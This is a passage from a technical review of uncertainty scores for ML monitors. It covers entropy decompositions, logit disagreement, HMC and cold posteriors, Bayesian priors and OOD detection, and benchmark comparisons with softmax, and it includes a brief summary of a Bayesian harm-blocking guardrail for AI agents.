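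The thesis also describes a prototype that computes with light. Generating random numbers for the samples takes time on conventional hardware, and analogue hardware has unwanted noise. The prototype uses the natural fluctuations of chaotic light for randomness, with a scheme for setting their size, so each run of the hardware is a sample. Software is more immediately useful for teams with ordinary processors. Daxberger and colleagues' library applies the Laplace approximation to an existing PyTorch network in a few lines of code, and *laplax* (2025) provides a similar tool for JAX, another widely used framework.

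## Turning several predictions into an uncertainty score

An ensemble or a Bayesian approximation gives a monitor several predictions for the same input, and the monitor has to reduce them to one number before it can apply a threshold. The usual scores are entropies, or differences between entropies, calculated from these predictions. Any of them adds almost no computation, but the choice of score affects which failures the monitor catches.

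### Splitting the entropy of the average

Let p₁ to p_S be the S predictions and p̄ their average. The entropy of p̄ is the predictive entropy. A program can also compute the entropy of each prediction separately and average the results, which gives the expected entropy. The mutual information I is the difference between the two:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathrm{KL}(p_s \,\|\, \bar p)$$

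The Kullback-Leibler divergence on the right measures how far one prediction lies from the average, so mutual information is zero when all the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. Rearranging the equation gives the usual form of the identity, in which predictive entropy equals expected entropy plus mutual information. Since work by Yarin Gal and colleagues in 2016 and 2017, many researchers have interpreted these three terms as total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively.

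Two pairs of networks show what the split adds (all values in nats):

| Predictions | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

The average is 50% to 50% in both rows, so predictive entropy is the same for the conflicting pair and the pair whose predictions both indicate an ambiguous input. Mutual information distinguishes them because it is higher when the predictions conflict.

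In either case the monitor should stop the system from acting alone, because the combined answer is as likely to be wrong as right. If the predictions conflict, someone should check where the input came from and label similar examples for retraining. An ambiguous input instead calls for a different kind of evidence, such as a blood test. A monitor that used mutual information as its only alarm would wrongly accept the ambiguous input.

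Mutual information also depends on the number of predictions, S. It cannot exceed ln S, so the maximum for two networks is 0.693 nats, regardless of the number of classes. The estimate is also too low on average when there are few predictions, so a threshold tuned with five predictions may be wrong for fifty.

The name comes from information theory, where mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here it measures how much knowing the true label would reduce our uncertainty about which network to believe. Suppose we trust the two conflicting networks equally, and the label turns out to be the first class. Bayes' rule raises our belief in the first network from 50% to 90%, and the entropy of that belief falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats. This drop of 0.368 nats equals the mutual information. For the ambiguous input, knowing the label would not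 change our belief in either network, because both gave it the same probability.

This makes mutual information a natural score for active learning, where researchers call it BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). The lecture notes *Bayesian Neural Networks & Uncertainty* caution that OOD detection is a different task, since it aims to determine whether an input comes from the training distribution rather than how much a model could learn from it.

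### Whether mutual information measures ignorance

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the arithmetic but deny that mutual information measures a lack of knowledge. Suppose a model has no information about how likely a certain kind of scan is to show a tumour, so it gives equal weight to every probability from 0 to 1. Predictive entropy is at its maximum of 0.693 nats, but 0.5 nats of that is expected entropy and only 0.193 is mutual information, so the split counts most of this complete ignorance as noise in the data.

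Mutual information reaches its maximum, also 0.693, when half the networks assign a tumour a probability of 1 and the other half assign it 0. This split arguably reflects more knowledge than a spread of predictions would, because it rules out every intermediate probability. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

They also object that the score changes when all the predictions shift by the same amount. If two networks put the probability of a tumour at 40% and 60%, the mutual information is 0.020 nats. If they put it at 80% and 100%, it is 0.075, although the gap is still 20 points. This is defensible, since certainty is a much stronger claim than 80%. But it is awkward for catching errors, because the networks at 80% and 100% agree on the diagnosis and still score higher than the networks at 40% and 60%, which disagree.

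Their experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and synthetic data. As the training set grew, expected entropy should have approached the true noise level from below, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. When they reduced the images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, yet mutual information mostly stayed very low. They also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on random polygons. With the Laplace approximation, almost all the added uncertainty was mutual information, whereas with a deep ensemble expected entropy rose too. How uncertainty divides between the two terms therefore depends on the approximation as well as the input.

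Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer a way to interpret such results. They treat expected entropy as an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after infinitely many more training examples, and mutual information as an estimate of the uncertainty those examples would remove. Both estimates can be far off, because a model with little data has to use its own predictions in place of the missing examples.

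The error can be large for the ignorant model. If every scan of this kind shows a tumour, enough labelled examples will lower the entropy from 0.693 to zero. If half of them do, the entropy will stay at 0.693. Mutual information was 0.193 in both cases, the average reduction over everything the model considered possible. Bickford Smith and colleagues found large errors of this sort even in simple models that allow exact Bayesian inference, and the errors shrank with more data.

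They add that the reducible part depends on which data one collects, as Young's two-region example also showed. Mutual information is still useful in active learning. In their comparisons, it selected better training examples than predictive entropy did, even where predictive entropy better estimated the long-run reduction. This is probably because active learning depends on what the model will learn from the next label, which mutual information tracks more closely.

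Bickford Smith and colleagues would replace the two-way split with a measure derived from the decision at hand. If ℓ(a, y) is the cost of taking action a when the truth is y, the uncertainty of a prediction p̄ is the expected cost of the best available action:

$$h(\bar p) = \min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \bar p}\,[\ell(a, y)]$$

The uncertainty score here is the lowest expected loss among the available actions. When every wrong label has a loss of 1 and every right one has a loss of 0, the score equals 1 − MSP of the averaged prediction. Suppose instead that a missed tumour has a loss of 20 and an unnecessary recall has a loss of 1. If the averaged probability of a tumour is 10%, the expected loss is 0.9 for recalling the patient and 2 for clearing her, so the score is 0.9. If the probability is 90%, recalling her has an expected loss of only 0.1, so the score is 0.1. Entropy is 0.325 nats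 in both cases. Expected loss seems the right starting point for a safety monitor, provided the probabilities are calibrated well enough to multiply by losses.

### How closely the two terms track each other

A hospital could try to sort ambiguous scans from unfamiliar ones by expected entropy and mutual information, but this works only if the two scores pick out different inputs. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on ImageNet with twelve methods, including deep ensembles, MC dropout, SWAG and a last-layer Laplace approximation. They measured the rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 when both put the images in the same order. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. (Jaeger and colleagues could not tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart empirically either.)

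Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains relatively few ambiguous photographs, so models are also less well trained on them. Using a different decomposition, Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this scarcity explains a correlation of at most 0.45.

The softmax function probably adds to this effect. Suppose two networks each output two logits, and the gap between the logits is always 1 larger in the second network. If the gaps are −0.5 and 0.5, the probabilities are 38% and 62%, and the mutual information is 0.030 nats. If the gaps are 4.5 and 5.5, the probabilities are 98.9% and 99.6%, and the mutual information is 0.0008 nats. The same difference in logits produces over thirty times as much mutual information on the ambiguous input as on the one both networks classify confidently.

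An ordinary network's softmax output and a Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, were less correlated, with a rank correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was also the best at recognising mildly corrupted photographs, but Mucsányi and colleagues had trained it on the same corruptions, and its advantage disappeared when they made the corruption one level more severe. The feature-density method of Mukhoti and colleagues uses a similar idea and came last on the same test, with an AUROC of 67.5%, despite its good results on unseen classes. Combining different kinds of score is promising, but a hospital would have to check each score on its own scanners.

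### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Mutual information often detects unfamiliar inputs less well than predictive entropy, although it should do better if it captured what a model doesn't know. *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) compares the two using Bayesian networks trained with variational inference and 500 posterior samples per prediction. It also tests a remedy that measures disagreement between logits. The last three columns below give the share of unfamiliar images that each score misses when its threshold flags 5% of familiar ones.

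| Familiar / unfamiliar data | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, predictive entropy | AUROC, logit disagreement | Missed, mutual information | Missed, predictive entropy | Missed, logit disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / Fashion-MNIST | 95.8% | 98.8% | 98.1% | 28.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| MNIST / Omniglot | 96.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 18.5% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| MNIST / KMNIST | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.8% | 15.0% | 15.6% | 11.7% |
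| MNIST / notMNIST | 95.4% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 24.8% | 22.1% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 94.8% | 96.7% | 96.8% | 33.6% | 21.6% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 53.5% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| CIFAR-10 / Places365 | 93.7% | 94.5% | 95.3% | 41.9% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-10 / Textures | 93.9% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 43.8% | 37.1% | 34.0% |

Predictive entropy beat mutual information on every dataset except KMNIST, a set of Japanese characters, where mutual information was negligibly better. At a usable threshold, mutual information missed almost five times as many pictures of clothing as predictive entropy did, even though the differences in AUROC look small.

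One reason is that each network's own entropy also tends to rise on unfamiliar inputs. Predictive entropy includes that rise, while mutual information subtracts it. In an informal note, Andreas Kirsch (2021) describes the extreme case, in which every member of an ensemble learns to spread its probability evenly over all classes when an input belongs to none of them. With ten classes, predictive entropy would then be 2.30 nats, the highest possible value, and mutual information would be zero. Training on examples of unfamiliar data pushes networks towards this behaviour.

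Mutual information should compare more favourably with predictive entropy when familiar inputs are often ambiguous, because ambiguous inputs have high predictive entropy, as unfamiliar ones do. Raina's familiar datasets contain mostly clear images, so they don't test this.

Logit disagreement avoids the compression that softmax causes. For each sampled network, the program takes the logit z_s of the class that the averaged prediction chose, replaces any negative value with a tiny positive one, and divides by the total over all S networks to get a weight η_s. The score is

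$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_{s=1}^{S} \eta_s^2}$$

If all the logits are equal, D equals S. D falls towards 1 as one network's logit dominates, so a low value is a warning. Four networks with logits of 16, 12, 8 and 4 have weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a D of 3.3 out of 4. If the only other class has a logit of zero in every network, the networks' mutual information is only 0.006 nats, because softmax turns all four logits into probabilities above 98%.

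Logit disagreement and predictive entropy each had the better AUROC in four comparisons. Logit disagreement missed fewer unfamiliar images in five comparisons, including all four with CIFAR-10. For the CIFAR-10 comparisons, however, Raina multiplied the standard deviations in the network's linear layer by 100 at prediction time to make the samples vary more, so an unmodified posterior might give different results.

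It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from disagreement. D = S / (1 + (σ/μ)²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logits. D therefore falls when the mean logit is smaller, even if the standard deviation stays the same. Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller logits. Raina did not compare D with the mean logit alone. If the mean logit did equally well, a team could drop most of the 500 samples.

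Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, found the same problem with features. They repeatedly passed an image through a digit classifier with dropout on and measured how far apart the resulting feature vectors were. By ordinary distance, the features of unfamiliar letters were less spread out than those of digits, because the letters' vectors were shorter. Measured by direction alone, the letters' features were more spread out, as expected. A monitor that uses MC dropout already computes these features, so it could add this score without running the network again.

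### Shared blind spots and larger networks

Disagreement between the networks cannot reveal an error they all make. Suppose every training image of a tumour came from one hospital, whose scanner leaves a mark in the corner. Every network in an ensemble may learn to look for the mark. If each gives a healthy scan with the mark a 99% probability of showing a tumour, predictive entropy is 0.056 nats and mutual information is zero. Starting the networks from different random weights doesn't help if training leads them all to the same shortcut.

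Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, shows that averaging can also hide disagreement. Four networks that predict (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have a mutual information of 0.368 nats. Pairing each network with one that disagrees and averaging their predictions gives (0.5, 0.5) for both pairs. The mutual information between the pairs is then zero, even though the networks within each pair still disagree. Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of different sizes and found that, as the groups grew, the mutual information between them shrank and became somewhat worse at detecting images of house numbers, which the networks were not trained on.

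He suggests that a wide network may behave like such a group, because it averages over many internal units. If so, large networks could agree with one another even when their internal components disagree. In a separate theory, an ensemble of infinitely wide networks also has no disagreement under certain training conditions, because its members all converge to the same function from any random start.

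Kirsch tested this on ensembles of ten small MNIST classifiers. Making the classifiers 128 times wider reduced the average difference in mutual information between clothing and digits from 0.188 to 0.100 nats. But the AUROC for telling them apart rose from 82.4% to 84.8%, so the ranking improved slightly. A threshold chosen for the narrower models could therefore fail on wider ones, even if their scores rank inputs just as well. Widening may harm the ranking on harder data. Kirsch cites earlier work in which similar ensembles became substantially worse at detection on CIFAR-10.

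In a further experiment, Kirsch extracted ten subnetworks from one wide network by training masks that switched off some of its weights. Their disagreement was close to that of ten separately trained networks. This fits the idea of a hidden ensemble, though Kirsch accepts that it doesn't prove that averaging causes the loss of disagreement. The extracted ensemble's predictive entropy was worse at detecting clothing than the original network's softmax entropy, so recovering the disagreement did not produce a better monitor.

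### Which score to try first

A good starting score for detecting ordinary mistakes on familiar kinds of input is 1 − MSP of the averaged prediction, or the expected loss if some errors are much worse than others. Mutual information is a poor first choice because it doesn't measure ambiguity, which causes many of these mistakes.

Predictive entropy is the best score to try first for detecting unfamiliar inputs when ordinary inputs are mostly clear, but mutual information or logit disagreement is a better first choice when many are ambiguous. Mutual information is also good for choosing which flagged inputs to label for retraining.

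A score based on disagreement cannot detect a mistake that all the networks make confidently. Feature density may detect some of these mistakes, but to find the rest, the team needs labelled examples from the settings where it uses the system.

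## Whether a more accurate posterior makes a better monitor

The scores in the previous section depend on which networks are averaged, and in practice those networks come from a rough approximation to the posterior. If the monitor performs poorly because of that approximation, more accurate sampling should improve it. But the cause may be the model itself, meaning the prior over the weights and the likelihood that connects the weights to the labels. In that case, even perfect samples from the posterior would have the same problem. Results from the most accurate posteriors computed so far for image networks suggest that the model causes a good part of the problem.

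### Sampling with little regard for cost

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, computing the gradient over the whole training set at every simulated step. One sample took 70,248 steps, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. They ran three chains from different starting weights, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, which left 720 networks to average. The run took more than 60 million passes through the training data, about 120,000 times as many as training one ordinary network. They say the approach is impractical for most uses but offer it as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

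They tested every method on clean photographs and on CIFAR-10-C, the same photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five intensities. The middle column below gives the share of clean photographs on which a method chose the same class as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). For HMC itself, it gives the agreement between one chain and the other two.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement with HMC, clean | Accuracy, corrupted |
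|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.6% | 92.7% | 76.4% |
| Full HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 70.9% |

On clean images, methods closer to the reference were generally more accurate. The ensemble was closer to it than variational inference was, even though ensembles have a weaker Bayesian justification. On corrupted images, the reference did worst. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that an approximate method's good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that it approximates the posterior poorly.

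Better sampling did not clearly improve calibration either. The single network was badly overconfident, while the other methods tended to be slightly too cautious. The ensemble and variational inference had the best calibration. Individual HMC networks were often overconfident too. On some test images, the probability they gave the correct class swung between near 1 and near 0 across successive samples, and only the average was reasonable.

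The test closest to monitoring is detecting unfamiliar images. Using the MSP of the averaged prediction, HMC had an AUROC of 85.7% on CIFAR-100 and 88.1% on house numbers, while the ensemble had 85.3% on both. HMC's gains of 0.4 and 2.8 points required about 2,400 times as many passes through the training data. Mukhoti and colleagues got 94.4% on house numbers from the softmax entropy of a single network with a different design, so the choice of network can matter far more than the accuracy of the posterior.

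Nobody can prove that a sampler has found the whole posterior. About 91% of the CIFAR-10 class probabilities had converged by a standard test that compares variation between chains with variation within them, but some weights clearly had not. The run's samples still approximate the posterior much better than any method a monitoring team could realistically use.

### Weights that the training data never constrained

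A companion paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), explains the failure on corrupted images. Its explanation starts with the black corners of MNIST images.

1. A corner pixel is zero in every training image. The first layer multiplies it by a weight, and the product is zero whatever the weight is.
2. The weight therefore has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats it as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule leaves its distribution unchanged, so its posterior is its prior.
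3. Every sampled network has a random draw from the prior in that position. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the same weight to zero, because a nonzero value adds to the penalty without improving the fit.
4. In use, noise or fog brightens the corner. The ordinary network ignores it, but each sampled network multiplies it by a random weight and passes the result on.

With many such pixels, the disturbance can be as large as the signal. Suppose 100 corner pixels go from 0 to 1 and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. The input to a first-layer unit then shifts randomly, with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 = 1. Averaging over the samples does not cancel these shifts, because ReLU units output zero for all negative inputs. If the unit's input was zero before, its average output rises from 0 to about 0.40.

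The same thing happens along any direction in which the training inputs never vary, and constant pixels are the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, for example, the training data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior spread. Weight decay makes the two weights equal, so an ordinary network doesn't respond to differences between the pixels. In a convolutional network, the relevant inputs are the small patches that the first layer processes.

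Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to MNIST digits along chosen directions. The Bayesian network and the ordinary one were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions in which the training images varied most, but only the ordinary network was robust along the 50 in which they varied least. The Bayesian networks did well on rotated or shifted digits, since these changes mostly preserve the relations between pixels. On brightened and foggy digits, a convolutional Bayesian network with a heavy-tailed prior did no better than random guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. For the CIFAR-10 residual network, the largest gap they highlight is on heavily pixelated photographs, where HMC reached 44% accuracy and the ordinary network 69%.

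Methods that take less compute largely avoid the problem of random values in unused weights because they stay close to ordinary training. An ensemble averages networks whose unused weights have all decayed towards zero, SWAG samples around the path of an ordinary optimiser, and MC dropout modifies an ordinary training run. Weight decay is essential, because without it the unused weights would keep their random starting values.

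The companion paper's remedy is a prior with little variance in the directions where the training inputs hardly vary. For first-layer weights w and inputs with covariance matrix Σ, the prior is

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Computing Σ needs no labels. With this prior, the Bayesian networks became competitive with ensembles in most tests, although on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images they still did worse than a single ordinary network. The improvement is good evidence that the prior, and not the sampler, caused much of the damage.

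These results are mainly about accuracy, but the same mechanism could help a monitor. When a corner pixel lights up for the first time, the sampled networks respond differently, so they should disagree more on an input that a monitor ought to flag. An ordinary network that ignores the corner gives no warning, but often none is needed because its answer is still right. A Bayesian network could therefore have a better AUROC for detecting corrupted images while making more errors and sending more cases to reviewers.

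### The cold posterior effect

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that the Bayesian average could lose to a single network even on clean data, and that distorting the posterior fixed this. The distortion uses a temperature T, which here acts on the distribution over weights and not on the logits:

$$p_T(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto \bigl[p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\bigr]^{1/T}$$

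At T = 1 this is the true posterior. A "cold" posterior has T below 1 and concentrates on the best-fitting networks, as if each training example had occurred 1/T times. In the earlier example of two networks judging a scan for a tumour, lowering T to 0.5 changes their posterior probabilities from 75% and 25% to 90% and 10%. The averaged chance of a tumour then rises from 75% to 84%.

On CIFAR-10, Wenzel and colleagues found that accuracy improved markedly once T fell below about 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the average beat both the true posterior and a single ordinary network. For classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were between roughly 0.01 and 0.2. They also found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors, sometimes by accident.

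If the prior and the likelihood were right, T = 1 should be best on average, so the effect means that the sampling, the likelihood or the prior is wrong. Wenzel and colleagues found little evidence that the sampling was at fault. Their stochastic-gradient sampler matched HMC on small problems and passed diagnostics on the large ones. Adlam, Snoek and Smith showed more directly in 2020 that the effect can arise without sampling error. They found it in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula, whenever the model overestimated the noise in the data.

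Data augmentation is the best-supported explanation for the CIFAR-10 result. Augmentation trains the network on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image, but the likelihood still counts each image once. Cooling the posterior may roughly compensate. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code on a network without batch normalisation. Lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with augmentation, but lowered it from 84.3% to 80.8% without. They also got good results on IMDB at T = 1 with the code's default settings, which casts doubt on the original finding for IMDB. Leaving out augmentation is a poor solution, however. Wenzel's ordinary 20-layer network reached 92.2% with augmentation, more than the 720 HMC networks reached without it, though the two set-ups differed in other details.

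Another explanation is that the likelihood ignores how people build datasets. Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2020 that if an image enters a dataset only when S people independently agree on its label, the right likelihood is the usual one raised to the power S. A standard model would then need a temperature of about 1/S to make up for the missing power. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, tested this using copies of a trained network as the labellers. The effect appeared when they filtered both the training and test images, but not when they filtered only the training images. Without augmentation, it was also absent on the real CIFAR-10 and on SVHN (the house numbers), although people had curated both. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) likewise concludes that curation can explain only part of the effect.

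Noci and colleagues found their strongest evidence against the prior by shrinking the dataset. The log-likelihood is a sum over all n examples, while the log-prior is added only once, so the prior matters more when n is small. On SVHN without augmentation, they found no cold posterior effect with the full dataset, but they did find one with random subsets, and it grew as the subsets shrank from 32,768 images to 4,096. They conclude that augmentation, curation and a bad prior can each produce the effect alone, and they expect no simple fix.

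Zhang, Wu and colleagues show theoretically, in work included in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only if the resulting posterior underfits. This result makes it reasonable to tune the temperature, but it also gives less reason to single out the posterior as the distribution to approximate.

Cooling reduces the disagreement between networks that a monitor can use, and accuracy doesn't measure this loss. In the tumour example, the mutual information falls from 0.166 to 0.086 nats as T goes from 1 to 0.5, because the network that disagrees with the rest loses most of its weight. At T = 0 with a single best network, no disagreement remains. A team that tunes T for accuracy should therefore check separately whether its alarm still catches the failures the team cares about.

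Cooling the posterior also doesn't reliably fix the corruption problem. A temperature of 0.001 made a small HMC network about as robust to noise on MNIST as an ordinary one. In the companion paper's wider tests, a temperature of 0.01 improved performance under some kinds of noise, worsened it under brightness and stripe corruptions, and helped little on average.

More recent work replaces the single temperature with several. Rosa, Arbel and Nguyen (2026), in *Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty*, divide the weights into blocks and choose the distribution q that minimises the expected loss plus a penalty for leaving the prior. With two independent blocks, and q independent across them, the objective is

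$$\mathbb{E}_q[\mathcal{L}(\theta)] + \gamma_1\,\mathrm{KL}(q_1 \,\|\, \pi_1) + \gamma_2\,\mathrm{KL}(q_2 \,\|\, \pi_2)$$

where ℒ is the negative log-likelihood and π₁ and π₂ are the priors. Setting both γ₁ and γ₂ to 1 gives the usual variational objective, and a smaller value lets the data dominate in that block. Rosa and colleagues use this to prune unneeded units from Bayesian networks. It would not help with the dead pixels, though. If a block has no effect on the loss, the objective is lowest when q equals the prior there, whatever γ is. Cooling the whole posterior does shrink such weights, because it sharpens the prior as well.

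### What the prior implies about unfamiliar inputs

Bayes' rule does not guarantee that a Bayesian network will be uncertain away from its training data, though people often expect it to. The posterior weights the functions that fit the training labels in proportion to their prior probability. If these functions all give the same confident prediction for an unfamiliar input, the averaged prediction will also be confident, even with exact inference.

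Predicting a number y from a number x shows how much depends on the prior. Suppose the prior allows only straight lines through the origin, and we observe one noise-free point at x = 1. That point fixes the slope, so the posterior variance is zero everywhere, even at x = 1,000. Now suppose the prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that a kernel k(x, x′) defines by saying how strongly the values at two inputs go together. After the same observation, the variance at x is

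$$v(x) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,1)^2}{k(1,1)}$$

With the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the variance is 0 at x = 1, 0.63 at x = 2 and almost 1 at x = 4. Both calculations are exact and use the same data, but only this prior makes the variance useful for flagging distant inputs.

Christian Henning, Francesco D'Angelo and Benjamin Grewe (2021) apply this reasoning to neural networks in *Are Bayesian Neural Networks Intrinsically Good at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* Infinitely wide networks correspond to Gaussian processes, which allow exact inference for regression. They found that the kernels of common architectures give uncertainties that do not reflect where the training data lie. Finite networks sampled with HMC gave consistent results. They conclude that a Bayesian network detects unfamiliar inputs only if its prior over functions makes it do so.

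The prior over functions comes from the architecture as well as from the distribution over weights. When Wenzel and colleagues drew untrained residual networks from a standard Gaussian prior, a typical draw assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. Changing the variance of the prior did not remove the cold posterior effect. Izmailov and colleagues are less worried about Gaussian priors, because accuracy in their tests changed little across a wide range of variances and for two alternative distributions. They also think the architecture shapes the prior over functions more than the distribution over weights does. They therefore disagree with the critics mostly about whether current priors are good enough for prediction, and a prior that is good enough for prediction can still be poor for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

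If the prior makes the network uncertain a short distance from the training data, the monitor will flag images from a new scanner, but it will also flag many new images that the network could have classified correctly.

### The case for Bayesian methods

Theodore Papamarkou and colleagues (2024) defend Bayesian deep learning more broadly in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning Is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*. They argue that deep learning research concentrates on accuracy on large image and language datasets and neglects uncertainty, continual learning and scientific data, where Bayesian methods have more to offer. They acknowledge the practical obstacles and suggest combining Bayesian methods with large pretrained models.

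This argument should be strongest for small datasets, because many different networks can fit a few examples, but a bad prior also does the most harm there. The evidence is mixed. When Wenzel and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 training set, the true posterior's performance got worse gradually, while the test loss of ordinary training rose sharply. On IMDB, the Bayesian average deteriorated faster than ordinary training did. The companion paper on covariate shift also reports cases where Bayesian networks did worse than ordinary ones on very little data, because a small sample leaves more directions unconstrained.

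In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a guardrail that estimates the probability that an AI agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Averaging over hypotheses about the world could hide a danger that only an unlikely hypothesis predicts, so they look for the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible.

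A simplified version of the argument starts from a true hypothesis τ* with prior probability P(τ*). For any chosen δ, the posterior probability of τ* stays above δP(τ*) at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the observations depend on one another. With the same probability, the true risk of an action x is then at most the worst prediction among the hypotheses above that level:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau:\; P(\tau \mid \mathcal{D}) \,\ge\, \delta P(\tau^*)} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

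If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of 1% and δ is 5%, the guardrail must include every hypothesis with a posterior probability of at least 0.05%. Suppose one of these, with a posterior probability of 0.1%, predicts certain harm and the others predict none. The average risk is 0.1%, which might be low enough to pass, but the cautious bound is 100%.

The guarantee assumes that the true hypothesis is among the candidates, that its prior probability is not too small and that someone has defined harm correctly. It also assumes a correct posterior, and the evidence from neural networks on this point is discouraging. A wrong likelihood or prior violates the assumptions even if the sampling is perfect. If the assumptions hold, the guardrail may still block many safe actions, because one hypothesis that predicts harm is enough to stop the agent.

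Accurate sampling alone would not make the bound usable either. The HMC experiment kept 720 networks. That many independent samples from the posterior would have only about a 30% chance of including a given hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.05%. A guardrail that uses the bound would have to search for dangerous hypotheses directly.

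## Softmax and Bayesian scores compared on classifiers

Few teams have enough compute for the sampling described in the previous section, so they usually choose between the softmax output of one network and an approximation that takes less compute, such as MC dropout or a small ensemble. In most tests on classifiers, averaging several predictions helps mainly by making the classifier more accurate. The averaged score is at best slightly better at finding the remaining errors, and under some kinds of distribution shift the averaged system does worse than a single network. Bayesian scores improve on softmax the most when the networks are trained on very few images.

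### Rules for a fair comparison

Which score performs better can depend on how they are tested. For a fair comparison, Jaeger and colleagues require a test on the classifier's own failures and a measure, such as AURC, that also accounts for changes in accuracy. They also require several kinds of distribution shift, because a method that works on images of unseen classes may not work on blurred images of known ones.

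In tests with unseen classes, Jaeger and colleagues remove the familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. The usual protocol for OOD detection treats every familiar image as one that should pass without an alarm, so it penalizes a score for flagging a misclassified one, even though that alarm would be useful. After the removal, the failures are all images of unseen classes, and the successes are all familiar images that the classifier got right.

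Bernhardt and colleagues add that MC dropout should be compared with the softmax output of a network trained with the same dropout, because dropout during training changes a network even if it is turned off for prediction. They point out that Maddox and colleagues, in their work on SWAG, took their softmax results from a network trained without dropout, as did Neil Band and colleagues in a 2021 benchmark on retinal scans. Part of any difference in those tests could come from the training and not from the uncertainty score.

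### Dropout averaging across many kinds of shift

Jaeger and colleagues trained classifiers on six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN), camera-trap photographs of wildlife (iWildCam), photographs sorted into 13 broad categories (BREEDS), and slides of lymph node tissue (CAMELYON). They tested the classifiers on familiar images and, depending on the dataset, on corrupted images, unseen varieties of known classes, images from new places, or unseen classes. For each dataset they used a fairly small convolutional network and a larger vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

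Their version of MC dropout averages 50 passes. The table below compares the MSP of a single pass (before the arrow) with the MSP of the average (after it). AURC is multiplied by 1,000, so a value of 93.0 means an error rate of 9.3% among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds.

| Network and test images | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, corrupted | 72.8% → 75.0% | 86.5% → 86.6% | 93.0 → 81.4 |
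| Convolutional, CAMELYON, familiar | 94.0% → 95.2% | 89.2% → 90.6% | 10.1 → 6.93 |
| Convolutional, CAMELYON, new hospital | 73.9% → 73.6% | 71.2% → 70.0% | 143 → 151 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.2% → 89.9% | 92.8% → 91.8% | 9.77 → 18.2 |
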